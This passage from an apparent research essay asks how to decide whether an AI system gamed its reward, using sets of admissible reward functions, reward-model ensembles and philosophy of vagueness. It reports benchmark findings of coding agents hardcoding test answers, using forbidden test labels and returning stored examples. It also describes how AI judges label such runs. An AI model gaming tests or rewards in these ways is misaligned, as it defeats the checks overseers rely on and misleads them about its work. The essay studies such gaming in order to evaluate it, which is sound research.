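The same argument works for rewards. Let $\pi$ be the suspect and $\pi'$ any other policy, and consider

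$$\max_{\pi'}\min_{R\in\mathcal R}\big[J(\pi',R)-J(\pi,R)\big]=\min_{R\in\mathcal R}\max_{\pi'}\big[J(\pi',R)-J(\pi,R)\big].$$

The right side is the suspect's smallest shortfall from the best policy under any admissible reward. If the suspect is optimal under none of these rewards, every shortfall is positive. Because the set of rewards is closed and bounded, some reward in it gives the smallest shortfall, so the smallest shortfall is positive. The left side is therefore also positive, which means that a single policy $\pi'$ beats the suspect under every admissible reward. Conversely, if some policy beats the suspect under every admissible reward, the suspect is optimal under none.

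The equation holds because the difference in return is linear both in the visit frequencies and in the reward. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses this linearity to prove that the maximum and minimum can be swapped for the return itself, and subtracting the suspect's return doesn't affect the proof. It also gives a version for finitely many rewards, in which any policy that no other policy beats under every reward is optimal for some weighted average of the rewards.

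That version explains why the ordinary lap was never the best option under rewards A, B or C, yet neither the shortcut nor the careful driver beat it under all three. The list of three rewards isn't convex, so it leaves out compromises such as a reward made of one quarter B and three quarters C. Under that reward, the lap is the best of the three options, scoring 0.55 against 0.525 for the careful driver and 0.475 for the shortcut.

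The set also has to be closed. Schervish and colleagues describe a convex set that is missing part of its boundary. One option is not the best at any point in the set, but no mixture of the other options beats it everywhere in the set. That option would tie for best at one of the missing boundary points.

The equivalence means that checking an accusation has two possible outcomes. Either some admissible reward makes the behaviour optimal and the accusation fails, or some other policy beats the behaviour under every admissible reward and the accusation holds. For a finite list of rewards, a linear program can find such a policy, if one exists, by maximising its smallest gain over the behaviour. This check is much easier than some related problems, such as the one in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012). Oh and Kim look for the policy whose greatest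 possible shortfall is smallest, which is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case quickly). Their method first lists every policy that is the single best choice for some feasible reward, and that list can be very long.

If the policy that beats the suspect also earns more written reward, the suspect is merely poorly optimized. This can't happen if the suspect already earns the most written reward possible, so the test is most useful for systems that developers have trained very thoroughly.

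### Written rewards that a system could game

Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards hackable, meaning that gaming is possible, if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. In their example, a household robot chooses which rooms to clean among an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the written reward counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the written reward from 0 to 1 and lowers the owner's from 2 to 1. If the written reward counts both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. A plan that cleans more of the counted rooms gains at least one room and loses at most the kitchen, so it never cleans fewer rooms in total.

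The rewards become hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic half the time earns 0.5 under the written reward but 1.5 under the owner's. The first policy therefore earns more written reward even though it is worse for the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions are unhackable across all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is trivial. A trivial reward function gives every policy the same return.

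The main idea of the proof is geometric. Ignore any part of the rewards that can't affect a comparison between policies, and let $w$ and $v$ be vectors of length 1 pointing in the directions of the two rewards. If the rewards are non-trivial and rank policies differently, the angle $\theta$ between $w$ and $v$ is greater than zero. Now change the visit frequencies slightly in the direction $w-v$. The return under the first reward changes in proportion to

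$$w\cdot(w-v)=1-\cos\theta>0,$$

and the return under the second in proportion to

$$v\cdot(w-v)=\cos\theta-1<0.$$

A small change to a policy can raise its expected return under one reward function and lower it under another. Such a change is always possible if the policy has some chance of taking every action. Skalse and colleagues show that looking only at nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't avoid the problem, because those sets also leave room for small changes in every direction.

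The theorem implies that if an admissible set contains two non-trivial rewards that rank policies differently, every non-trivial written reward is hackable with at least one of them. To be unhackable with both, the written reward would have to rank policies exactly as each of them does, which is impossible. Designers who accept both rewards as readings of their intent therefore can't find a non-trivial written reward that is safe under both, unless they restrict what the system can do.

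An evaluator therefore says very little by reporting that a system could have gamed its reward under some admissible reading. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Their definition also counts behaviour that earns a great deal of true reward but little written reward, and training is unlikely to find such behaviour. For example, they note that a robot learning to wash dishes probably won't solve climate change in the process.

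A written reward can also be hackable with each reward in the set even when no single behaviour could be bad under all of them. In the seven-second example, the written reward is hackable with both the three-second and twelve-second rewards. But no behaviour can do better than a baseline at 7 seconds and worse at both 3 and 12. To support an accusation under the unanimity rule, an evaluator has to find one behaviour that does worse under every reading.

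### Why a finite list of policies is different

If the robot can choose only from a finite list of policies, a written reward may be safe under several conflicting readings. Suppose the reward is 1 for each clean room, and the owner may value the attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1, 1.5 and 2, or at 2, 1.5 and 1. The readings differ on whether the attic or the kitchen matters more, but under both, any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the robot must pick one set of rooms to clean, without randomizing, it has eight options, and earning more written reward never makes the result worse under either reading. The readings rank two options differently only when both have the same number of clean rooms and so earn the same written reward.

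Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a finite list of policies, every reward function has a non-trivial partner that is unhackable with it but ranks the policies differently. To find the partner, they gradually change the original reward and stop as soon as two policies that it ranked differently become equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem's conditions to require that the visit frequencies of the listed policies do not all lie on one line. This condition rules out, for example, a list of only two policies where the original reward prefers one of them. Any non-trivial partner must then either prefer the same policy, which makes it equivalent, or prefer the other, which makes the pair hackable.

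An evaluator may well have a finite list to choose from, such as the saved versions of a system from one training run. If the written reward is unhackable on that list with respect to every admissible reward, the version with the most written reward is at least as good under each of those rewards as any version with less. But this guarantee doesn't cover new versions produced by further training.

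### Enlarging the set

When rewards are added to the set, a condemned or cleared policy can become undecided, but an undecided policy can't become condemned or cleared. If a policy does worse than the baseline under every reward in the larger set, it also does worse under every reward in the smaller set, so it was already condemned. The same argument applies to clearing a policy, which also requires every reward to agree.

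Decision theory has a similar result for sets of probabilities. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares rules for choosing when the probabilities are uncertain. One rule rejects an option only if another has a higher expected value at every probability in the set, so a smaller set leaves fewer acceptable options. Worst-case choice lacks this property and usually picks a single option even when nothing is known about the probabilities. In a dispute about gaming, adding a reward can likewise change majority and worst-case verdicts in either direction.

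Adding weighted averages of reward functions already in the set does not change a unanimous verdict or the preferences the set represents. An evaluator can therefore include every compromise between A, B and C without checking each one. If the set has flat sides, the evaluator only needs to check its corners.

Adding a reward to the set matters much more when it is not a compromise between existing ones. A developer who can add rewards after an accusation can always defeat it by adding the written reward, while an accuser who can remove rewards can keep only those that count against the system. An evaluator should therefore report which rewards were in the set and when the designers agreed to them.

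Reporting how much the set could grow before the verdict no longer held is also useful. The inequality that Karwowski and colleagues proved for cones around the written reward also holds for a cone around any other reward. In the two-place boat example, the cone can be centred on the course-only reward, with racing as the baseline. Racing earns 2 under that reward and circling earns 0, so every reward within about 77 degrees of course-only ranks circling below racing. The written reward, which paid 3 for a step of circling, lies about 87 degrees away.

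The unanimity rule can therefore condemn circling over a wide cone around course-only, while even the majority rule can't condemn it over a cone of the same width around the written reward. The evaluator still has to justify putting course-only at the centre. But people who disagree about the details of the designer's intent can accept the verdict as long as every reward they would admit lies within 77 degrees of course-only.

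## Several reward models and several judges in work on language models

Some researchers already train language models against several learned rewards, and some use several AI judges to decide whether a system gamed its task. Both practices resemble using an admissible set, but the rewards or judgments are usually repeated attempts to estimate a single standard.

### Three ways to combine reward models

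Training a language model against a reward model, which predicts people's preferences, can teach it to write answers that the reward model scores too highly, such as long or flattering ones. One remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately for the same task. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) credit Coste and colleagues (2023) with three rules for combining the scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

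Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 1 and two give it 0, while all ten give another answer 0.6.

| Rule | Disputed answer | Undisputed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.60 |
| Average minus twice the variance | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Only the average favours the disputed answer. With a penalty smaller than 1.25 times the variance, the third rule would favour it too.

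Hahami and colleagues show that the three rules are versions of one formula. Imagine an adversary who can move weight towards the reward models that give low scores, but pays a cost for departing from equal weights. If $\beta$ sets the size of that cost, $K$ is the number of models and $r_i$ are their scores, the lowest value the adversary can reach is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big).$$

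A very large $\beta$ gives the average, and a $\beta$ close to zero gives the minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve, the result is the third rule, which subtracts the variance divided by $2\beta$ from the average. The disputed answer's scores are far from a bell curve, so at $\beta=0.05$ the formula gives it 0.08, while the third rule gives it $-0.8$, lower than the score from any of the ten models.

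The paper also derives a version with the opposite sign, in which disagreement raises an answer's score. At $\beta=1$, the cautious version gives the disputed answer 0.70 and the optimistic one gives it 0.86. A developer therefore still has to decide how cautious to be when the reward models disagree. The paper has no experiments, and its formula depends on an accurate estimate of the spread of scores. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five reward models, the relative error in the estimated variance is about 71 percent.

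### What disagreement between reward models measures

Eisenstein and colleagues also studied ensembles in 2023. According to Hahami and colleagues' summary, ensembles reduced reward hacking, but the members could share errors, and the minimum could do worse than the average when the ensemble was small or its members too similar. Members that learn from the same data can be expected to share errors. If the people who labelled the answers tended to favour long ones, every reward model will probably score long answers too highly, and none of the three rules can correct that. The five members of the ensemble in the max-min experiments all started from one pretrained network, so they had little chance of avoiding this problem.

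An ensemble of reward models can also agree when people don't. Suppose 60 percent of annotators strongly prefer a short answer to a detailed one, and the other 40 percent strongly prefer the detailed one. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences, if one answer scores $d$ points more than another, people choose it with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$. With unlimited data, every reward model will therefore score the short answer higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The ensemble shows no disagreement, although the annotators are deeply divided, and it has learned a mild preference that no annotator holds.

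Reward models may score a kind of answer that rarely appears in the data very differently, even if every annotator would judge it the same way. This disagreement is estimation error, so collecting more labels removes it, but more labels don't remove disagreement among the annotators themselves. The spread of an ensemble is therefore a reasonable measure of unknown intent, provided the models don't share the same errors, but it doesn't measure indeterminate intent.

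*RewardUQ* (2026) makes the first use explicit. It defines a reward model's uncertainty as uncertainty, due to limited feedback, about a "true underlying reward". It compares several ensemble and Bayesian methods of estimating this uncertainty on accuracy and calibration, meaning how well the predicted probabilities match how often people prefer an answer. The network's size and starting point made the most difference. The paper concludes that most earlier studies could have done better with other design choices, especially by starting from a network already tuned for reward modelling. Using a larger network wouldn't change a designer's indecision between short and detailed answers.

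Reward models can give an answer different scores even when they agree on how it compares with another answer. Suppose one model scores two answers 2 and 1, and another scores them 6 and 5. Both score the first answer one point higher, but *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident only if the two answers' ranges of plausible scores don't overlap, and here they overlap widely. Intervals had the same problem with the 99-second and 100-second wins. The ensemble method in *RewardUQ* reduces this problem with a training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero. Without such a correction, a rule that penalises disagreement may penalise an answer only because the reward models have different zero points.

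### A cautious start that may backfire

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that training a language model to stay closer to a trusted reference model made it quicker to exploit a flawed reward later, the opposite of what developers often hope. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters on a fixed set of preferences, at three levels of closeness to the reference model. They then trained each version further to raise the average score of three small reward models, and checked its accuracy on school mathematics problems. Their measure of hacking adds up the periods when the reward models' score, relative to its starting value, ran ahead of accuracy. It was 31.1 for the version kept least close to the reference model, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the one kept closest. Average disagreement among the reward models also rose, from 1.80 to 2.03 and 2.09.

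This is weak evidence for a general rule. Sahoo and colleagues used three settings and one family of models, and they report no repeated runs. The later training also penalised the more conservative versions more heavily for changing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the first stage.

Their explanation also has problems. They argue that conservative training makes a model's answers less varied and pushes them away from the reward models' training data. But the variety was nearly the same in all three versions, and the most conservative version's answers were closest to that data. In the appendix, they even derive that variety should rise with conservatism. The gap between score and accuracy was also negative for most of the training and at one point fell to about minus three million, probably because the calculation divided by a starting accuracy close to zero. The experiment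 gives a reason to test a cautious starting point before relying on it. It did not test the minimum rule, because the later training used the average.

### Rewards for people who want different things

A reward model needs information that ordinary training data leave out to represent the annotators who disagree about length, such as who gave each label or what they wanted the answer for. Researchers call this missing information hidden context. A model that recovered it could learn one reward function for people who want short answers and another for people who want detail. Both functions would remain no matter how many labels the developers collected, as the members of an admissible set should when intent is indeterminate.

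Some reward models partly represent disagreement between people. *RewardUQ* mentions a family of methods that predict a mean and a variance for each answer, so the variance can reflect noise in people's preferences. These methods could mark the short answer as disputed even with unlimited data. But a variance for each answer doesn't show that the people who like one short answer also like the next, so it can't be used to score a whole policy as one group of people would. The variance may also reflect careless labelling.

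GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a distribution over whole reward functions. They separate two sources of uncertainty, a request that leaves the user's preferences ambiguous and a reward model that is an imperfect copy of the reward. Their method draws $n$ answers $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$ from the policy, takes the best one under each reward function, and averages the results:

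$$\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\mathbb{E}_{Y_1,\dots,Y_n\sim\pi}\Big[\max_i R(Y_i)\Big].$$

Suppose one reward function gives 1 to a short answer, another gives 1 to a detailed answer, and the two are equally likely. A policy that always writes short answers has an average reward of 0.5, and so does one that writes each kind half the time. Under the new objective with two draws, the first policy still gets 0.5, but the mixed policy gets 0.75 because at least one of its two answers is the right kind three times out of four. If the rewards are instead weighted 0.6 and 0.4, the best policy with two draws writes the two kinds of answer in those proportions. With three draws, the best proportions are about 55 to 45.

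In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small network with two opposite rewards. One was given for numbers with the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and the other for numbers with the opposite parity. The two rewards average to zero for every answer, so the network learned nothing from ordinary training, but with the new method it learned to produce both kinds. In another experiment, each of four rewards was given for correct mathematical answers in a different length range. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while the new method covered all four ranges without losing accuracy.

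These rewards come closer to an admissible set than an ensemble does, because each is a complete reading and none is an error. But the experimenters wrote them, which leaves the hard part of finding out which readings people actually hold. A policy trained this way also satisfies each reading only some of the time. That may be a sensible response to an ambiguous request, but it doesn't settle whether a given answer was gaming.

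The paper's last experiment concerns unknown intent. Each mathematics problem had a panel of eight judges, of which six, three or one had the correct answer, and the language model had no information about which ones did. GX-Chen and colleagues report that their method withstood the wrong judges better than ordinary training, or training on the judges' minimum reward or their average reward minus the standard deviation. The comparison with the minimum seems unfair. Each judge gave a reward of 1 for its own answer and 0 for any other, so if every panel contained both right and wrong judges, no answer could earn a reward from all eight. The minimum was then always zero, which gave the model no training signal.

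### Two judges with the same instructions

Researchers also apply several standards when they label finished behaviour. In *BAITBENCH* (August 2026), Prasad, Anto and colleagues gave seven AI agents three kinds of data-modelling task, each with a shortcut that raised the score on a public test but failed on a hidden one. Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then judged whether each of 1,258 runs was reward hacking.

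The judges gave the same label to 93.6 percent of the runs. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so Prasad and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected if each judge handed out labels at random in its usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Here it was 0.872. The correction matters most when hacking is rare. When the researchers behind *Countdown-Code* compared an AI monitor with human annotators on other programming tasks, one model's results showed 96 percent agreement but a kappa of only 0.60.

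Both judges labelled 681 of the *BAITBENCH* runs as hacking, and the paper's analysis of whether agents recognised their own hacking uses only those. Counting only agreed cases is the unanimity rule with judges in place of reward functions. Counting every run that at least one judge flagged resembles the designer's standard for caution. The choice makes little difference overall, but a great deal in one of the three tasks:

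| Runs labelled as hacking | All tasks (1,258 runs) | No-signal task (420 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| By both judges | 681 (54%) | 41 (10%) |
| By at least one judge | 755 (60%) | 96 (23%) |

In the no-signal task the labels were coin flips, so no honest method could reliably predict more than half of them. An agent could score higher only by luck or by fitting its solution to the public test. The judges' kappa fell to 0.52, which Prasad and colleagues attribute to their different thresholds for noise. Because the instructions didn't specify how far above 50 percent a score had to be to count as more than noise, the two judges came closer here to holding different standards than anywhere else.

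Another task contained data about users or devices, and the same ones appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could improve its predictions by looking up a user's past average. The lookup failed on the hidden test, which contained only new users. The judges agreed on 96.7 percent of these runs, but their shared prompt had already listed this overlap as an exploitable structure. A company that wanted predictions about its existing customers might welcome the lookup. In half the runs, the agents' instructions didn't rule out that goal and said simply to get the lowest error. In the other half, the instructions warned that gains from such overlap wouldn't count. The accusation of hacking is much stronger in the second half, where the judges and Prasad and colleagues between them still counted 54 percent of all runs as hacking, compared with 60 percent in the first.

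The agents were told not to use the public test's labels in any part of their solution. In the no-signal task, they often used those labels anyway to choose between candidate models. The judges' prompt again favoured the agents, classing this as a "process concern" that counted as hacking only if it affected the submitted solution. Someone who cared about the rule itself would have counted more runs as hacking, but neither judge was asked to apply that reading.

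Agreement between such judges gives some protection against careless mistakes, provided they don't make the same ones. Prasad and colleagues also collected human labels, mostly for difficult cases. Where the two judges agreed and the human gave a clear answer, the human sided with them in 18 of 23 cases. The other five cases show that two judges can be wrong together, but not how often agreed labels are wrong in general, because the researchers chose hard cases. As with reward models, adding judges with the same instructions can reduce estimation error without adding new interpretations of what the designer wanted.

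### Cases that benchmarks leave uncertain

*EvilGenie* shows how much ambiguity can affect the rate of apparent hacking. Nine of its 154 programming problems are ambiguous, because the tests accept only one of several correct outputs or contradict the problem's own description. Agents hardcoded answers to the tests far more often on these:

| Agent | Ambiguous problems (9) | Other problems (145) |
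|---|---|---|
| Codex | 44.4% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 2.1% |
| Gemini CLI | 22.2% | 0% |

With nine problems, these percentages represent only four, three and two runs. Some of the problems are also almost impossible to pass honestly, because the output the tests require is arbitrary. The runs may therefore show how agents respond to a faulty test rather than how willing they are to cheat on a fair one.

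The judges had trouble with the same problems. *EvilGenie* scores each AI judge against human review, so any disagreement with the reviewer counts as an error. GPT-5 made four such errors on the ambiguous problems, but the paper concedes that there was a reasonable argument for nearly all its labels. For example, GPT-5 flagged programs that calculated the right number and then printed it with exactly the decimal places the test expected, which the human reviewer didn't consider hacking. If both labels are defensible, the accuracy figure treats a disagreement about what counts as hacking as if it were the judge's error.

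In *OWE-Bench* (November 2026), Cole, Dimakis and colleagues handle uncertain cases more openly. Fourteen models made 2,912 attempts at long engineering tasks. AI reviewers read every attempt, and people checked each finding that counted. The researchers counted an attempt as an exploit only if the agent's commands themselves showed that it was pursuing the score without doing the intended work, and 38 attempts (1.3 percent) met that standard. They did not count eleven borderline cases, such as running measurements through an edited copy of a checking program, but listed them in the published data. They recorded ambiguous specification gaming separately.

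Ten of the 38 attempts are less clear than the rest. In these, the task asked for a program that turns unfamiliar drawings into three-dimensional models, and the agents submitted programs that returned stored copies of the public examples. Excluding these ten leaves 28. If the borderline cases are eleven further attempts, adding them to the 38 gives 49, and the rate is then between 1.0 and 1.7 percent, depending on which attempts are counted.

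The comparison between models depends more on whether the copied examples count as exploit attempts. If they do, Gemini 4 Argon has the most, with eleven against nine for Beam 1.0. If they don't, Beam still has nine, but Argon drops to eight and Kimi K3.1 drops from three to none. Readers have to decide whether copying the examples is gaming before they can say which model games its tasks most, and they can do so because Cole and colleagues publish the uncertain cases. Their approach is close to the rule with three verdicts, but it uses one definition of an exploit, rather than a set of reward functions, to determine which cases are borderline.

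Other researchers avoid borderline cases by deciding in advance what will count as hacking. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, plant opportunities to cheat in text-based games, such as a hidden file that contains the solution, and a program flags any agent that opens it. The labels are consistent and easy to produce, and nobody can adjust them after seeing the results. But the program applies a single definition of hacking, so it also flags an agent that opens the file out of curiosity and then ignores it.

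For a panel of judges to work as an admissible set, each judge would need a different reading of the designer's intent. In the *BAITBENCH* tasks, one judge could assume that the predictions are for existing users, another that they are for new users, and a third that any forbidden use of the test labels counts as a violation. If an agent looked up users' past averages, the first judge would pass it and the second would flag it, because the designer had left open which users the predictions were for. All three would flag an agent that copied the test labels into its solution, since copying them breaks the rule and doesn't help predict results for either kind of user.

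## Whether the set removes the indeterminacy or moves it

A critic can argue that using a set of rewards only shifts the doubt about what the designers meant, without reducing it, to the question of which rewards belong in the set. People who can't tell which reward the designers meant may find it just as hard to tell which rewards are admissible. For example, the three hypothetical judges of the *BAITBENCH* tasks disagree only because somebody gave them three different readings of the task. Somebody else might have added a judge who assumes that half the customers are new, or left out the one who treats any use of the forbidden labels as a violation.

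### Borderline cases of "admissible"

Philosophers call this problem higher-order vagueness, which is vagueness about where the borderline cases begin. Twilight lies on the border between day and night, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but nobody can say exactly when twilight starts either. A designer who accepts any trade-off from 3 to 12 seconds per place in the boat race would likewise struggle to explain why 12 seconds is acceptable and 12.1 is not.

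Fine spells out the regress. If more than one way of making a language precise is admissible, we can pick an admissible set of them. If more than one set is admissible, we need a set of sets, and so on. Fine finds no natural place to stop, although he remarks that our intuitions seem to run out after the second or third step.

For accusations of gaming, one extra step does less damage than the regress suggests. Suppose three people disagree about how many seconds a place can reasonably be worth, and give ranges of 3 to 10, 3 to 12 and 4 to 15. A suspect boat finishes third in 90 seconds, and the baseline wins in 97, so the suspect does worse whenever a place is worth more than 3.5 seconds. Under the unanimity rule, the verdict is "gaming" with the third range and "undecided" with the other two. No two of these ranges could give opposite definite verdicts, because they overlap, and a reward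 in both sets can't count against the boat in one and in its favour in the other. As long as the candidate sets share at least one reward, a dispute about the edge can change a verdict from "gaming" to "undecided", but never to "not gaming".

An evaluator could also require a verdict to hold in every candidate set. Adding this level makes the evaluation more cautious, but it amounts to requiring unanimity over one larger set, here 3 to 15 seconds, and people can dispute the limits of that set too.

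Fine says one way to end the regress is to treat anything that looks at all borderline as a clear borderline case. He thinks the only alternative is that the collection of admissible readings is itself vague. Keefe (2000), who defends a form of supervaluationism, accepts something like this alternative, holding that "admissible" is a vague word and that a theory of vague language may use vague words. *Supervaluationism without Gaps* (2013) cites Timothy Williamson's explanation of how supervaluationists can accommodate higher-order vagueness, in which admissibility depends on where one starts. For example, 13 seconds may be admissible relative to a value of 12, and 14 relative to 13, even though 14 is not admissible relative to 12.

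Philosophers can leave the limits of a set indeterminate, but an evaluator who searches the set with a linear program has to give the program definite limits. Some arbitrariness is therefore unavoidable, though the evaluator can at least run the search with several different limits.

Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, grants that stipulating a new category for borderline cases wouldn't make a language precise, but doubts that this commits us to a regress, a "vertiginous hierarchy of borderline kinds". Even if Wright is right, the critic of sets needs only one unclear boundary. *Higher Order Vagueness*, a thesis written with Keefe's help, argues that vague terms have no correct semantics and that theorists should consider what they want a semantics for. By analogy, there may be no correct admissible set, only sets that are better or worse for a purpose, such as training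 a boat or claiming that it misbehaved.

### Behaviour that fits opposite intentions

Evidence about the designer can narrow the set, but how far depends on the assumed model of the designer's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without assuming such a model. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The pair fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. To favour the observer, they assume complete knowledge of the policy and the environment.

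Every reward function still fits, because for any $R$ there is a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward. An observer can also turn a sensible explanation upside down. Let $-p$ be the planner that responds to each reward as $p$ would respond to its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi.$$

Suppose the designer of the boat takes the controls and drives ordinary laps. All of these explanations fit the laps equally well:

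| What the designer wants | How the designer chooses |
|---|---|
| To finish early | Sensibly, with some lapses |
| Not to finish early | By doing the reverse of what would achieve it |
| Nothing in particular | By driving these laps whatever the reward |
| To take exactly the actions they took | By maximising immediate reward |
| To avoid exactly the actions they took | By minimising immediate reward |

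A system that optimises a reward inferred in this way could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that applies when nothing is known about the reward. It shows that for any policy, there is some reward under which the policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest shortfall possible.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. A short program can get from any fitting pair to the policy by applying the planner to the reward. Another short program can build the last three explanations in the table from the policy. So for each of them, and for every fitting pair $(p,R)$,

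$$K(\text{explanation})\le K(p,R)+c,$$

where $c$ is small in any reasonable programming language. These three explanations are therefore among the simplest there are. The upside-down explanation differs from the sensible one only by two minus signs, so their complexities also differ by at most $c$.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the simplest ones. It has to include the details of human biases, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and a person's judgements about their own values can change with the order of the questions. Nobody has found a simple method of reading people's preferences from their behaviour, either. This last argument is weak, since people may have missed one, and Armstrong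 and Mindermann acknowledge that it proves nothing. But the result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on this part of the argument.

Two explanations of "comparable complexity" can still differ in probability. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a ten-bit difference makes one explanation about a thousand times as probable as the other. However, the choice of programming language can determine which explanation is shorter, and that choice is not evidence about the designer. Armstrong and Mindermann note that in a contrived language, the sensible pair could even be a single symbol.

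An observer who makes no assumptions about the planner has to admit every reward along with its opposite. No policy can do worse than the baseline under both, so the unanimity rule never rules out any policy. To get a useful set, the observer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People regularly agree about what others want, so they must already share such assumptions, which they can't have learned from observation alone.

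Recent work finds similar limits. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone still learning to act well, whose average regret shrinks over time. In general, their behaviour reveals only which action they prefer in each situation. Stronger assumptions about how they make mistakes allow better estimates, but the paper notes that one standard model would require people to know the value of every action perfectly. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds with identical records of a person who prefers a different action in each. A method that sees only the records must produce the same answers in both worlds. Its probabilities of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most one, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them, however long the records are.

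That paper adds that reliable statements of preference, experiments or justified restrictions on the possibilities can distinguish the worlds. Asking the designer is the obvious remedy, but the answer is also behaviour, and a designer who did the reverse of what they wanted might also say the reverse. Treating the answer as reliable is therefore a normative assumption, though a very reasonable one. Some researchers instead learn how people behave from tasks where the reward is already known, an approach that *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses. This helps in practice, but someone must first establish those rewards in another way.

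### Rules that fit every past case

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) gives the most general version of the problem. Suppose you have only ever added numbers below 57. Kripke defines "quus" as an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Everything you have done with the plus sign fits quus as well as addition. When you answer that 68 plus 57 is 125, a sceptic can ask what makes it true that you meant addition all along, so that 5 would have been wrong.

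In the boat race, the deviant rule might be "finish the race, unless there is a lagoon with three reappearing targets, in which case collect points", which fits everything the designers said before they saw the lagoon. Kripke's sceptic goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann by arguing that even knowing everything about a person's past, including their thoughts, would not settle what they meant.

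A set of rewards doesn't remove the indeterminacy. "Any value from 3 to 12 seconds" is also a rule that can be extended to new cases in unintended ways. Writing the rewards as code leaves less open, because code gives a definite number for every input, but people still have to decide which events in the world count as finishing.

One reply is that the designers meant the ordinary rule because they were disposed to object if anyone had shown them the lagoon. This resembles Charles Sanders Peirce's definition of vagueness, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A statement is vague if, for some possible cases, it is intrinsically uncertain whether the speaker would have allowed or excluded them had they considered them. By this test, Alice's intention about lava isn't vague, but an intention about seconds and places may well be. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make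 mistakes, and that we can't identify the mistakes unless we already know the rule. An observer who has to infer a planner and a reward together faces the same problem.

Another reply, associated with David Lewis, is that some properties are more natural than others and so are better candidates for what people mean. Addition is more natural than quus, and "finish the race" is more natural than the same rule with an exception for lagoons. This gives a good reason to reject odd exceptions, but no reason to prefer a penalty of 5 seconds to one of 6.

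Kripke answers by appealing to community practice, a view he attributes to Wittgenstein. We say that someone means addition when their answers agree with ours and we would correct them if they said that 68 + 57 is 5. Players of CoastRunners and the researchers would presumably have corrected anyone who took the lagoon for the goal. But nobody has a practice of correcting people over exactly how much a finishing place is worth, so this answer too supports the verdict that the lagoon was not the goal while leaving those exact values open.

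If the sceptical argument succeeds, it applies to a single true reward, and to arithmetic, as much as to a set of rewards, so it isn't an objection to sets in particular.

### What doesn't depend on the edge

A defender of sets can concede that the set's boundary is unclear but deny that every verdict depends on it. If a boat does worse under every reward that anyone has proposed, the evaluator doesn't have to decide which of those rewards are admissible. Fine makes a similar point about logical truths, which hold under every way of making a language precise and so are true even if it is unclear whether a particular way is admissible.

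Economists who infer preferences from choices have found something similar. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result on predicting what people would do in unobserved circumstances. Some of these predictions are settled even when the data only partly determine people's rewards, beliefs and discount factors. Others are sensitive to the assumptions, so researchers have to check each prediction separately.

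The defender can also point out that designers are free to state a set before they see any behaviour. Ordinary speakers have less freedom with vague words. The encyclopedia's example is the question of whether someone who cuts one head off a two-headed man has decapitated him. A speaker could declare that "decapitate" means "remove a head", but this would change the subject rather than answer the question. A designer who announces after the race that points were acceptable all along is also changing the subject, but an announcement made before training becomes part of what the designer asked for.

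Who makes the choice also matters. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, worry that when a language model reduces a term with several legitimate interpretations to one, the authority to decide what the term means moves from publicly accountable people to the companies that design and deploy the model. When institutions settle the meaning of a disputed term, they usually follow a recognisable procedure and give reasons that others can challenge. A published set of rewards also gives critics something to challenge, whereas a model's label of "hacking" may depend on one reading of the task without anyone noticing that there were others.

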